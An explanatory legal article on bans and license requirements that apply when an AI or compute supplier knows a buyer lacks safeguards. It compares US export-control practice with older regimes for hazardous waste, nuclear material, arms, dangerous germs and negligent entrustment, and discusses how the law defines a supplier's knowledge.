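# Rules against supplying AI to buyers known to lack safeguards

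## What is a ban on supplying a buyer known to be unsafe?

A knowledge-based restriction, as lawyers sometimes call it, is a ban or license requirement that applies only if the supplier knows, or counts in law as knowing, a particular fact about the buyer or the use. Under export controls, for example, a company may sell an ordinary pump abroad without asking permission until it learns that the pump is going to a nuclear weapons program. In the last few years governments, mainly the US government, have begun to apply such restrictions to artificial intelligence. *Beyond the Chip* (2025), a note by the law firm Masuda Funai, uses the term for US guidance of May 2025. Under that guidance, a company renting out computing power could need a license if it had "knowledge" that the customer would train AI models for parties in restricted countries.

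A hypothetical case illustrates such a rule. A cloud company gets an order from a small firm that wants to rent a powerful AI model and build a paid chatbot on it. The model is good enough at chemistry and computer security to be of real help to someone with bad intentions. The firm states on the sign-up form that it has no security staff and that anyone with a credit card can open a chatbot account. The firm means no harm, but its access keys would be easy to steal, and it would not know who was using the chatbot or for what purpose.

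### The five parts of the rule

A legislature that wanted to stop this sale would first have to define which models the law covers. "Powerful" is too vague for a statute, so the law would probably need a list of models or a technical threshold. The legislature would also have to define what counts as supply. The model stays on the cloud company's machines and the firm sends it questions over the internet, so a law about "sales" or "deliveries" might not cover the arrangement.

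The ban also depends on what the supplier knew or had reason to know. Knowledge is easy to show here because the buyer admitted on the sign-up form that it lacked safeguards. Without the form, the cloud company might still have seen that the firm's website promises anonymous accounts. It would then have had reason to know, meaning that it had facts from which a reasonable supplier would infer the truth, whether or not this supplier did. It is hard to decide how much a supplier must notice before the law treats it as knowing, and much of the rule's force depends on the answer.

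The recipient condition is the fact about the buyer that the supplier must know for the rule to apply. In the invented case, that fact is that the buyer lacks safeguards. Safeguards are the buyer's own measures against theft, misuse and accident, such as security, customer screening, monitoring and trained staff. The condition is hard to draft because it must settle how weak those measures have to be. A firm with no security staff lacks safeguards, but it is unclear whether a firm with one overworked administrator does.

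The last part of the rule is the consequence. The law may prohibit the company from supplying the buyer at all. It may instead require a license, which is nominally less strict because the cloud company can go ahead once a government agency agrees, but if the agency never agrees, the effect is the same as a ban. Or the law may impose liability, so that a company that supplies the buyer despite what it knows owes a penalty or damages.

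### The agency behind most of the AI examples

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civil and military uses, and many purely civilian goods. *Part 730*, BIS's general introduction to the regulations, defines "export" broadly to include sending non-public data abroad electronically and even showing technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Only a small share of exports needs a license. BIS may require one because of what the item is and where it is going, or because of who will use it and for what. A rule that depends on the use is called an end-use control.

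One short end-use control has all five parts. BIS forbids anyone to export or transfer certain technology without a license if they know at the time that it is for a foreign project to power ships with nuclear reactors. The item is the technology, the act of supply is the export or transfer, the state of mind is knowledge, the recipient condition is the reactor project, and the consequence is a license requirement. This requirement applies in addition to the ordinary list of controlled goods, so it can cover a shipment that the list alone would not restrict.

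This kind of ban fits AI less neatly. BIS's *Part 772* defines an "item" as "commodities, software, and technology". The definition doesn't include services, and renting out a model looks a lot like a service.

### Three ways for a buyer to be unfit

The reactor rule and the invented rule both depend on what the supplier knows, but they would stop quite different buyers. A recipient condition can concern missing safeguards, a forbidden purpose, or a forbidden identity or location, and a buyer can meet one condition and fail another.

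Suppose there are three buyers. The first is the careless firm from the opening case, an American start-up with American owners and staff. The second is a large hospital in Shanghai that wants the same model to help its doctors read scans. The hospital has a security team, logs every query, and gives access only to doctors it has vetted. The third is a shipyard designing a nuclear-powered vessel. It is very well guarded and is in a country friendly to the United States.

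| Buyer | Are its safeguards adequate? | Is its purpose allowed? | Are its identity and location allowed, if the rule excludes China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | No |
| Careless American start-up | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-guarded shipyard with a reactor project | Yes | No | Yes |

The "yes" for the start-up's purpose deserves some suspicion. Its own purpose is innocent, but it is passing the model on to strangers whose purposes nobody has checked. A purpose rule that covers only the direct buyer therefore misses the danger here. Customer screening, which is a safeguard, would have dealt with it.

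American rules for AI have so far relied mostly on identity and location, with some use of purpose. The compute rule that BIS put into force in November 2026 depends on where a data center's customers, or their ultimate parent companies, are headquartered. The order the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026 was broader. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, it required a license before Anthropic gave two named models to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. The Shanghai hospital and the best-run hospital in Toronto would both have needed that license, but the start-up would not.

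At least one American chip rule does require safeguards. In January 2026, BIS published conditions in the Federal Register for exporting certain advanced chips to China. One requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a company takes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. But this is a condition for exporting under a license, so it applies whether or not the supplier knows of any failing, and it covers only buyers already subject to controls because of their location. The same conditions also exclude transactions that the end-use and end-user controls prohibit, so a buyer has to pass on all three counts.

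Careless domestic buyers have received little attention partly because BIS administers a law about exports. BIS describes some of its controls as a way to keep goods from countries or persons that might put them to "uses inimical to U.S. interests", and a Texas start-up with poor security is not an adversary. Convenience probably matters too, since a supplier can usually look up where a company has its headquarters but can't easily judge its security from outside. The identity test also has a substantive defense, because a careful foreign hospital may still have to obey its own government if officials demand access. That defense is reasonable for some buyers and some models, but it doesn't address the risk from a careless domestic start-up.

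In practice, the conditions also overlap. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip exporter has to consider who a foreign data center's customers are, and it can only learn that from the data center. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the exporter to keep records of the data center's customer checks. If the data center cannot or will not give enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before it goes ahead. So a data center that does not screen its customers can lose a chip purchase under a rule that appears to concern only headquarters.

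### Other ways to handle the same buyer

A government worried about the start-up has other options. It could require a license for every sale of a powerful model, so that an official would judge each buyer and the cloud company's knowledge would not matter. It could require the supplier to build safeguards such as refusals and filters into the model itself, so that even a careless buyer would have little to misuse. Or it could allow the sale but make the supplier pay for any resulting harm, regardless of what it knew at the time. A ban based on the supplier's knowledge leaves most sales unaffected because it applies only when the supplier already knows the buyer lacks safeguards. Its weakness is that a supplier may not know this, or may prefer not to find out.

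### What an AI supplier hands over, and what it can take back

If the cloud company learns about the missing security staff a month after the deal, a rule that applies then is useful only if the company can still withdraw what it supplied. Whether it can depends on whether it supplied access to a model on its own machines, a copy of the model, or computing power.

Hosted access means using a model that stays on the provider's computers. Customers reach it through a website, an app, or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also places APIs that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own needs) in this middle range. All of these leave the provider in control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what a host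 can do after the sale: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, or retire the model.

A supplier's last resort, withdrawing hosted access, can take effect within hours. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Business Standard reports that Anthropic had disabled both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by late that evening. It disabled them for all customers, including Americans, although the order concerned only foreigners. Anthropic described this as necessary to ensure compliance. It probably had no way to sort its users by nationality in a few hours. Withdrawing access can therefore affect customers whom an order does not cover, and it does nothing about answers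 that customers have already received.

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Withdrawing access is therefore almost completely ineffective once a buyer has downloaded the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the host loses all its controls over a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open release irreversible for this reason. Developers can mark weights to recognize copies later, or work out which original a modified model descends from. These methods help an investigator trace a copy but not recover it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates them as beatable "with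 some effort", though they do make anonymous misuse harder.

The ban also works only when the developer has a specific recipient to assess. A developer that gives model weights to selected researchers who apply can refuse an applicant with no security, but if it posts the weights for anyone to download, it has no such recipient. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them must then check customers instead.

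Open weights also limit what a refusal achieves elsewhere. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with its best closed one on practical biological knowledge of the kind that worries weapons experts. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, and two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. This was one narrow test of 2025 models, but where a downloadable model is nearly as good, a buyer whom the cloud company turns away can download it instead.

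Compute is computing power for training or running AI models, and a customer can own it or rent it. Many AI developers rent because a data center with tens of thousands of specialized chips is so expensive to build. Unlike with hosted access, a customer renting compute brings its own model or trains a new one. The same cloud company may sell both services. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a compute provider can enforce rules, since it can restrict or cut off a customer that breaks them. A provider can therefore withdraw rented compute about as easily as hosted access.

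A seller cannot switch off chips that a customer has already bought by closing an account, and officials have been slow to order owners to do it. The Commerce Department announced that it would enforce license requirements for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered entities outside China, but the guidance did not make data centers stop using such chips, nor did it cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a new license if the owner of installed chips later turns them to a restricted use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centers already providing such service have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions", which threatens their next shipment but leaves the installed chips in place.

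Even rented compute is only partly recoverable, because the provider can't take back what a customer has already made with it. A firm that rents ten thousand chips for two months can train a model on them and download the weights at the end. If the provider then learns something alarming and closes the account the same day, the firm will still have the model.

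## Which older laws use such bans, and what do they require of the buyer?

A supplier that can't take back a product has to judge the buyer before handing it over. Suppliers of other dangerous goods faced this problem long before AI, and this section compares five of the resulting laws.

Three of these older laws are treaties, which set out what governments must forbid. The Basel Convention covers exports of hazardous waste, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) supplies of nuclear material, and the Arms Trade Treaty conventional weapons. The other two laws apply directly to suppliers. A US criminal statute, section 175b of title 18, forbids passing certain germs and toxins to an unregistered person. Under negligent entrustment, a claim that courts developed case by case, someone who lends a car to a known reckless driver must pay for the resulting injuries.

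| Rule | Whom does it bind? | Mental state | What makes the buyer unfit? | Who certifies the buyer? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention, Article 4(2)(e) | The exporting state | Reason to believe | Missing safeguards: it will not handle the waste soundly | The importing state, by written consent | No set penalty for the state; members must punish illegal traffic |
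| NPT, Article III.2 | Every member state | None | No international inspection, which exists to prevent a forbidden purpose | The International Atomic Energy Agency | No penalty in the treaty |
| 18 U.S.C. 175b(b) | Anyone who transfers the agent | Knowledge or reasonable cause to believe | No registration, which stands in for safeguards | Federal inspectors | A fine, up to five years in prison, or both |
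| Restatement (Second) of Torts, section 390 | Anyone who supplies an object | Knowledge or reason to know | Missing competence, a close relative of missing safeguards | Nobody | Liability for physical harm |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6(3) | The state authorizing the transfer | Knowledge | A forbidden purpose: atrocities and war crimes | Nobody outside the exporting state | National law decides |

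The rules differ most in who has to judge the buyer. For nuclear material and dangerous germs, an outside body inspects the buyer and the supplier checks the result. Someone lending a car must decide alone whether the driver is safe.

### Hazardous waste

The Basel Convention comes closest to a ban on supplying careless buyers. Article 4(2)(e), in InforMEA's text of the *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, forbids a state to allow an export if it has "reason to believe" that the recipient will not manage the waste "in an environmentally sound manner". A well-meaning recycler whose yard leaks fails that test. Sound management means taking "all practicable steps" to protect health and the environment, which is about as vague as "adequate security" would be in an AI statute. The parties left the criteria and technical guidelines to be decided at their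 first meeting.

Before the waste leaves, the importing state must consent in writing and confirm that the exporter and the disposal company have a contract for sound management, so the exporting state does not have to rely on its own impression of the recipient. Each person who takes charge of the waste signs a document that travels with it. The disposal company reports back when the waste arrives and again when disposal is complete. If the deal cannot be completed and nobody can find another sound way to dispose of the waste, the exporting state must ensure that it is returned, normally within 90 days. The country that produced the waste can never transfer its responsibility for sound handling to the importing country.

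Much still depends on importing governments, which may want the business or lack the staff to inspect a site. The parties eventually stopped relying on those governments for much of the trade. An amendment adopted in 1995, but in force only since December 2019, requires a listed group of mostly wealthy states to ban hazardous-waste exports to all other states, whether for disposal or recycling. The parties added a line to the preamble explaining that shipments to developing countries carry a high risk of unsound handling. An excellent recycling plant in an unlisted country can no longer receive these shipments because of its location, much as the careful Shanghai hospital would lose its model. The law began with safeguards and later added a location test, presumably for convenience, as with the AI rules based on headquarters.

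As a model for AI, the Basel Convention suits chips best, because they are physical goods. A data center can confirm delivery, and a government could order a shipment back. The convention suits model weights badly, because a buyer who returns one copy may have kept another. There is also no AI counterpart to the Basel guidelines, in which governments agreed on what sound handling by a recipient involves. The incentives differ too. A waste company is paid to take the waste and saves money by dumping it, while an AI customer pays for something it values and so has some reason to guard it. The AI customer has less reason to screen its own customers, as the start-up in the opening case failed to do, because they bring in revenue.

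### Conventional weapons

The ban in Article 6(3) of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013, ICRC copy) depends on how the weapons would be used. A state must refuse a transfer if it has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that someone would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. It must therefore refuse an army that it knows plans to shell civilians, even if that army locks its armories and keeps perfect records. Other articles address carelessness by requiring states to assess the risk that weapons will leak to unauthorized users.

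Lawyers disagree about how sure the exporting state has to be. On the narrow reading, it must be nearly certain. Supporters of that reading point to the law on one state's complicity in another's wrongdoing, whose drafters rejected an "ought to have known" standard. Control Arms, a campaign group that wants the treaty applied strictly, argues in its *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* (2026) that a sufficiently high likelihood is enough. It reads the treaty's "would" as weaker than "will" but stronger than "could", and notes that the negotiators rejected a proposal to ban only transfers made for the purpose of helping an atrocity. The wider reading suits a preventive rule better, since states tend to become nearly certain only after the killing has begun.

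Control Arms also treats the state as a single body, so an export office could not plead ignorance of a UN investigation that the same country's diplomats had helped set up. A cloud company would face a similar problem if its security team knew something that its sales team did not.

Under the treaty, no outside body certifies the buyer. The exporting state makes its own assessment, and the importing state may send it end-use documents. According to the ICRC text, if Article 6 does not prohibit an export, the exporting state must still carry out a broader risk assessment under Article 7 and refuse the export if the risk is "overriding". If the state learns of new concerns after approving the export, the treaty only encourages it to reassess.

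This approach could work for selling AI to a foreign security service with a record of abuses. The buyer is identifiable, its record may be public, and governments have embassies and intelligence agencies that can find out more. The approach would be of little use for sales to ordinary customers. A model has many more uses than a tank, and the same one can write both recipes and malicious software. A supplier will therefore rarely know at the time of sale what a buyer would do with it, so the approach wouldn't stop a sale to a careless start-up.

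### Nuclear material

Article III.2 in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* bars states from supplying nuclear material, or equipment made specially to process or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material will come under safeguards. The ban applies even to supplies for peaceful purposes. It is not strictly a knowledge-based restriction, because it applies regardless of what the supplier knows or believes, even if the supplier sincerely trusts the buyer.

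In this treaty, "safeguards" has a different meaning. It refers to checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that a country is keeping its promise not to turn the material into weapons. The checks do not cover the buyer's own precautions against accidents, so a reactor with poor fire doors could pass. The rule also depends on who the buyer is, because it does not cover supplies to the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The treaty sets no penalty for a supplier state that breaks the rule, and a member can withdraw on three months' notice.

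Article III.2 matters most for countries that never joined the treaty. A United Nations (2000) conference paper explains that such countries may have accepted no other duty against the spread of nuclear weapons. To get the fuel, they have to accept inspectors. This approach is attractive for AI because the few countries that control the supply could impose a standard on buyers who never agreed to it. Some proposals for an AI treaty borrow the idea.

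AI models are harder to account for than nuclear material. A nuclear inspector can compare the material a plant received with the material it still has, so a missing kilogram shows up as a discrepancy. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The comparison with nuclear material holds much better for chips, because an inventory can reveal missing chips and few companies make the best ones. Even for chips, though, somebody would have to create the inspectorate. The NPT's members without nuclear weapons accepted inspection by treaty, and an AI agency would need similar consent before it could inspect a data center abroad.

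### Dangerous germs and toxins

"Select agents" are germs and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin, that the US government thinks could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. According to the legal publisher FindLaw, section 175b(b) makes it a crime to transfer one to a person whom the supplier "knows or has reasonable cause to believe is not registered". This applies even if the unregistered laboratory is careful. The supplier has to find out only whether the recipient is registered, so sending a sample to a registered laboratory with bad safety habits is not an offense under this clause.

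Officials make the safety judgment earlier. A laboratory tells the Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run together, what it wants to hold, who will handle it and where. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory typically has to renew at least every three years. The law combines this safeguards test with an identity test, in which the FBI checks everyone who will have access against a statutory list of "restricted persons". The list includes fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, and most foreign nationals from countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. In 2024 the checks identified 18 restricted people, and 8,902 people held approval at the end of the year.

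Each transfer normally also needs its own approval. The recipient's certificate must name the specific agent, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An approval lasts 30 days but lapses immediately if the facts behind it change, according to the regulation on FindLaw. If a package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must tell the authorities immediately. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Transfer Guidance*, anyone in the country other than law enforcement must be registered to receive a select agent.

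This is probably the most useful precedent for the few AI models that could give real help to someone building a weapon. A government could register the research laboratories and security firms that have a good reason to use such a model, name the model on each certificate, and let suppliers check the register. The ease of copying models weakens this comparison less than the nuclear one, because germs also multiply. A laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial, so the law makes unregistered possession itself a crime. Model weights are still easier to copy, since that takes a disk and a fast connection rather than the equipment and skill needed to grow a culture.

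The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations at the end of 2024, and it carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers that year. Two of the fifteen new applications it reviewed dated from 2019. In 2025, the program took an average of 19 business days after an inspection to issue the final report, according to its later summary. A popular AI service could easily gain 230 business customers in a day, so a similar register for AI would have to cover very few models or use much lighter checks.

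Laboratory inspectors can also work from a scale of biosafety levels, each with its own protective measures. An AI register could start from the outside information security audits that many companies already pay for. Those audits would give some indication of how easily a thief could take the start-up's access keys, but probably little of whether the start-up knows who is using its chatbot.

Certification has a fairly good record with germs, by the Federal Select Agent Program's own account. The program knows of no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness among the public, from work in regulated laboratories since 2003. The laboratories still reported nine losses and 273 releases in 2024. Releases include workers' exposure to an agent, and none of them made anyone ill. These figures can't show how much the transfer ban contributed to the good results.

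A register also depends on an accurate list of the goods it covers. In 2004 Congress wrote specific section numbers from the health department's regulations into section 175b, and three months later the department moved its list to a different section. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019), this accidentally removed ricin from the criminal statute, and in 2018 a federal judge dismissed the case against William Gibbs, a Georgia man in whose car police had found ricin. The current statute no longer has the error. New AI models appear far more often than new toxins, so a list of powerful models would need constant revision, with many more chances for this kind of mistake.

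### Cars, guns and careless borrowers

Negligent entrustment does not rely on a register. Its best-known statement is section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that has no force until a court adopts it. Courts in several states, including Tennessee, have adopted the section. It applies to anyone who supplies a "chattel", meaning a movable object, to a person who is likely to use it dangerously "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise". The supplier must know or have reason to know of this danger, according to the wording in Cetient's copy of *Casebolt ex rel. Casebolt v. Cowan*, a Colorado case. The section's closing words, as they appear on vLex's page for *Priestly v. Skourup* (1935), make the supplier liable for the resulting physical harm.

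Judges have had to define unfitness. In the Kansas Courts' *Martell v. Driscoll et al*, an incompetent driver is one whose age, experience, physical or mental condition, or known recklessness leaves him unable to drive with ordinary care. A valid license presumably does not prove a driver competent, since a licensed driver well known for racing through town is still incompetent by that definition. Driving law therefore uses both methods. The state certifies drivers, and the person lending the car must still act on what he knows.

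Both tests are worth keeping. Checking a buyer's status is quick and gives the supplier a clear answer, but the answer may be out of date, since a laboratory can get careless the week after its inspection. A supplier that judges competence can respond to warning signs that no inspector has seen, but it has to guess how much caution a jury will later think reasonable, and a nervous supplier may turn away safe buyers.

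The rule is attractive for AI because a court could try to apply it now, without an agency or a technical standard. When the start-up wrote on its form that it had no security staff, it warned the cloud company about as clearly as a borrower who smells of whisky warns a car's owner. Courts have extended the rule before. In Vermont, someone who only provides the money for a car can be liable, according to Lexplug's summary of *Vince v. Wilson*. An article from the Colorado Bar Association also quotes a neighboring rule, section 308, about letting someone use a thing that is still "under the control of the actor". Hosted access looks a lot like that, so a provider that learns of trouble halfway through a contract might be negligent if it continues to provide access.

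Such a claim could fail for several reasons. A court may decide that access to a model is not a chattel. Judges already disagree about how far section 390 goes even for ordinary objects. In the Colorado case, a dissenting judge complained that the majority had played down the section's title, which limits it to a "Person Known to be Incompetent". The section also covers only physical harm, so it would not help someone whose bank account a fraudster emptied with the chatbot's help. If the culprit used downloaded weights, a victim might struggle even to show which supplier they came from.

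The main difficulty in applying Section 390 is that the start-up is a middleman. The section is about the person who will use the thing supplied, and the dangerous user would be one of the start-up's anonymous customers. The cloud company knows nothing about that customer, so a court would have to decide whether opening a chatbot to strangers is itself a dangerous way to use a model. Lawsuits over dangerous AI users may eventually answer that question.

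## When does the law treat a supplier as knowing?

The cloud company in the opening case learned from a sign-up form that its buyer had no security staff. Few buyers are that frank, so a law that required such an admission would stop very few sales. Many laws therefore treat some suppliers as knowing even though nobody told them directly. How far a law goes beyond direct admissions depends on the mental state it requires. Standards range from actual knowledge, which is the hardest to prove, to strict liability, under which the supplier's knowledge is irrelevant.

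### From actual knowledge to strict liability

Suppose a law forbids supplying a powerful model to a buyer that lacks safeguards. In each case, a cloud company supplies the same start-up, which has no security staff and offers anonymous chatbot accounts. The cases differ only in what happens inside the cloud company.

If an account manager reads the start-up's answer on the form and approves the account anyway, the company has actual knowledge. A prosecutor would need the form and some evidence that the manager read it. Such evidence can be hard to find because people who approve a doubtful sale rarely write down what they were thinking.

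Now suppose the manager hears from a colleague that the start-up probably has no security, and removes the security question from the form before sending it. The company never receives the admission, but courts call this willful blindness and treat it as knowledge. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances*. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and supplied its version to the American brand Sunbeam. According to the Court, Pentalpha worked from a fryer sold overseas, knowing it would carry no US patent markings, and then had an attorney evaluate its product without telling the attorney it was a copy. The Court held that a jury could find that Pentalpha had blinded itself to SEB's patent.

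The U.S. Supreme Court set out two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court intended the doctrine to require more than recklessness or negligence, so a manager who never thought about security would not be willfully blind. *Willful Blindness and Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (Blackman, 2011) quotes the Court's reasoning that people shouldn't escape a law by shielding themselves from clear evidence. Justice Kennedy dissented because he thought willful blindness was not knowledge and the majority had given no convincing reason for substituting one for the other.

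A law can also drop the requirement of a deliberate step. Suppose the manager leaves the form alone, but a reseller has told him that thieves twice stole the access keys the start-up had from its last provider. He thinks the start-up almost certainly has no safeguards, and he approves the account because it is the end of the quarter. He took no deliberate step to avoid finding out, so the *Global-Tech* test would be hard to meet. But he would count as knowing under a law that requires only awareness of a high probability.

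That standard still depends on what the manager himself believed. If he instead skims the reseller's message and honestly draws no conclusion from it, he still has reason to know of the problem, because a reasonable supplier with the same message would have seen it. But "reason to know" does not normally require him to look for more facts. Section 12 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the same summary of injury law that covers careless lending, distinguishes it from "should know". Only "should know" covers facts that the supplier would have found through inquiries it had a duty to make.

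Under strict liability, it doesn't matter what the supplier knew or could have found out. The cloud company would be in breach even if it had made every reasonable check and the start-up had deceived it with a forged security audit and an actor posing as its head of security on a video call. The ban on states supplying uninspected nuclear material works this way, since a state's sincere trust in the buyer doesn't excuse the supply.

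### What "knowledge" means in US export rules

Under section 772.1 of BIS's export rules (the EAR), as given in an article on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, knowledge includes being sure that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. It also includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning facts.

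The EAR's definition of knowledge is broader than the one in *Global-Tech*, which requires proof of deliberate avoidance. Under the EAR, such avoidance is one kind of evidence of what the exporter believed, but other evidence can be enough. If the EAR had a rule about missing safeguards, the manager who took the reseller's warning seriously and sold anyway would have had knowledge under it.

The definition is also slightly odd because it lists "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "know". Read literally, an EAR rule that uses "reason to know" still requires the exporter to have been aware of a high probability, which is more lenient than the phrase's usual meaning. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* glosses knowledge as "actual knowledge or reason to know", while the NYU article describes the high-probability test as aimed at willful blindness and reduces it to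 what the exporter really thought was happening. The difference probably matters less in practice, because officials infer awareness from the emails, orders and warnings the exporter had, and a reasonable supplier would have judged the buyer from the same material.

The same test has been part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, since 1988, and part of the EAR since 1996. In bribery cases, it deals with companies that pay through agents and don't ask where the money goes. BIS (2004) proposed to amend the definition, revise its list of warning signs and create a safe harbor for exporters, but the high-probability wording is still in force. The wording sets no numerical threshold. An exporter who thinks a forbidden use is 90 percent likely surely has knowledge, and one who thinks it is 5 percent likely presumably does not, but the range in between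 is a matter of judgment. That range matters more now because BIS increasingly emphasizes the full definition, which Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes as the most important trend in enforcement.

Under BIS's know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter should first look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. If there are none, it may rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to verify it. A red flag creates a duty to ask about the end use, end user or destination. The exporter then reconsiders everything it has learned. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the deal or put the facts before BIS, for example in a license application. An exporter that proceeds anyway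 risks being treated as having had knowledge.

The guidance also warns exporters, "Do not self-blind." A company should not cut off information that reaches it in the normal course of business, for instance by having sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. According to BIS, a policy of avoiding bad information would not protect the company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case. The company can't rely on one department's ignorance either, because BIS can attribute what an employee knows to the whole firm. BIS therefore wants firms to have procedures for reporting what employees learn to a responsible senior official, and it may treat the lack of them as self-blinding.

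A cloud company that deletes a security question from its form cuts off a normal flow of information, but a company that never asked the question does not. The guidance lets the second company proceed unless something else about the buyer looks wrong. A supplier can therefore limit what it will later be treated as knowing about a buyer's safeguards by asking very little from the start.

### When the regulator supplies the knowledge

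A regulator can narrow that gap by telling suppliers what to treat as suspicious. BIS does this by publishing red flags and sending private letters.

The guidance lists 29 red flags. Some need no expertise to spot, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers or a customer who turns down routine installation and training. Others are much narrower. If a buyer's building has a bridge or tunnel to a factory that makes advanced chips, the supplier has to find out whether the two are one plant. Once BIS has published a red flag, an exporter that sees it in a transaction can hardly claim to have noticed nothing unusual. One entry imposes an affirmative duty to determine how much of a foreign company is owned by parties on certain restricted lists, though BIS suspended that entry until November 9, 2026.

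BIS normally has to show that the exporter was aware of a high probability. But when the agency attaches a presumption to a red flag, the exporter counts as aware unless it can clear up the doubt.

BIS extended this idea in May 2025, in guidance on advanced computing chips designed in China, including some of Huawei's Ascend chips. A rule in the EAR, General Prohibition 10, forbids going ahead with a transaction while knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS had concluded that companies probably designed or made these chips with American software, technology or equipment that they had no license to use. It published that conclusion and warned that anyone who used such a chip without authorization might be breaking General Prohibition 10. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring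 "BIS's own knowledge onto industry". Since the announcement, BIS can argue that a data center in a third country knows of a high probability of a violation whenever it runs such a chip, even if it has no idea how Huawei got the chip made. BIS made an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

Hughes Hubbard (2025) expects BIS to use the guidance as groundwork for enforcement. BIS published red flags for chip sales on the same day as the guidance. Under its November 2026 rule, BIS presumes that a chip exporter has knowledge if a foreign data center will not provide enough information about its customers.

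The November rule is a regulation, but the May 2025 documents are only guidance, and *Supplement No. 3* states that it "does not change or interpret the EAR". A&O Shearman points out that skipping the checks recommended in May 2025 is not itself a violation. But BIS could treat skipping them as willful avoidance of facts, and so as reason to know. It could then be the main evidence against a company in a case about a later sale.

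A reasonable objection to this is that awareness is supposed to be a fact about the exporter, and an announcement that most chips of a certain kind are tainted doesn't show what a particular buyer believed about a particular chip. In BIS's defense, a company in this business ought to read what its regulator publishes, and it can ask its supplier for proof of authorization. That defense is stronger for a large chip distributor than for a small laboratory that bought two secondhand servers.

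BIS also writes to companies directly. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) lists four kinds of notice: supplier list letters, Project Guardian requests, red flag letters and is-informed letters. A supplier list letter concerns a specific foreign party that is not on BIS's public lists. A red flag letter warns a company that one of its customers has a record of passing goods on, which creates a high probability of a violation. That phrase is almost word for word the definition of knowledge. The company should then investigate, and can fill the order if it resolves the concern.

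An is-informed letter tells a named company that a specified transaction needs a license. The company can't avoid the requirement by investigating the buyer and finding it harmless, so in a later case BIS would mainly have to show that the company received the letter and went ahead without a license. Many end-use controls let BIS impose license requirements this way. According to National Law Review, the new data center rule lets BIS do so by informing a party that certain items present an unacceptable risk.

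Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026) mentions is-informed letters as a way to control individual AI models, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered just two. BIS doesn't have to write a regulation and wait for public comments before sending a letter, but it does have to learn of the danger. The letter binds only the company that receives it, so a rival that has no letter and no suspicions of its own may be free to make the same sale until BIS writes to it too.

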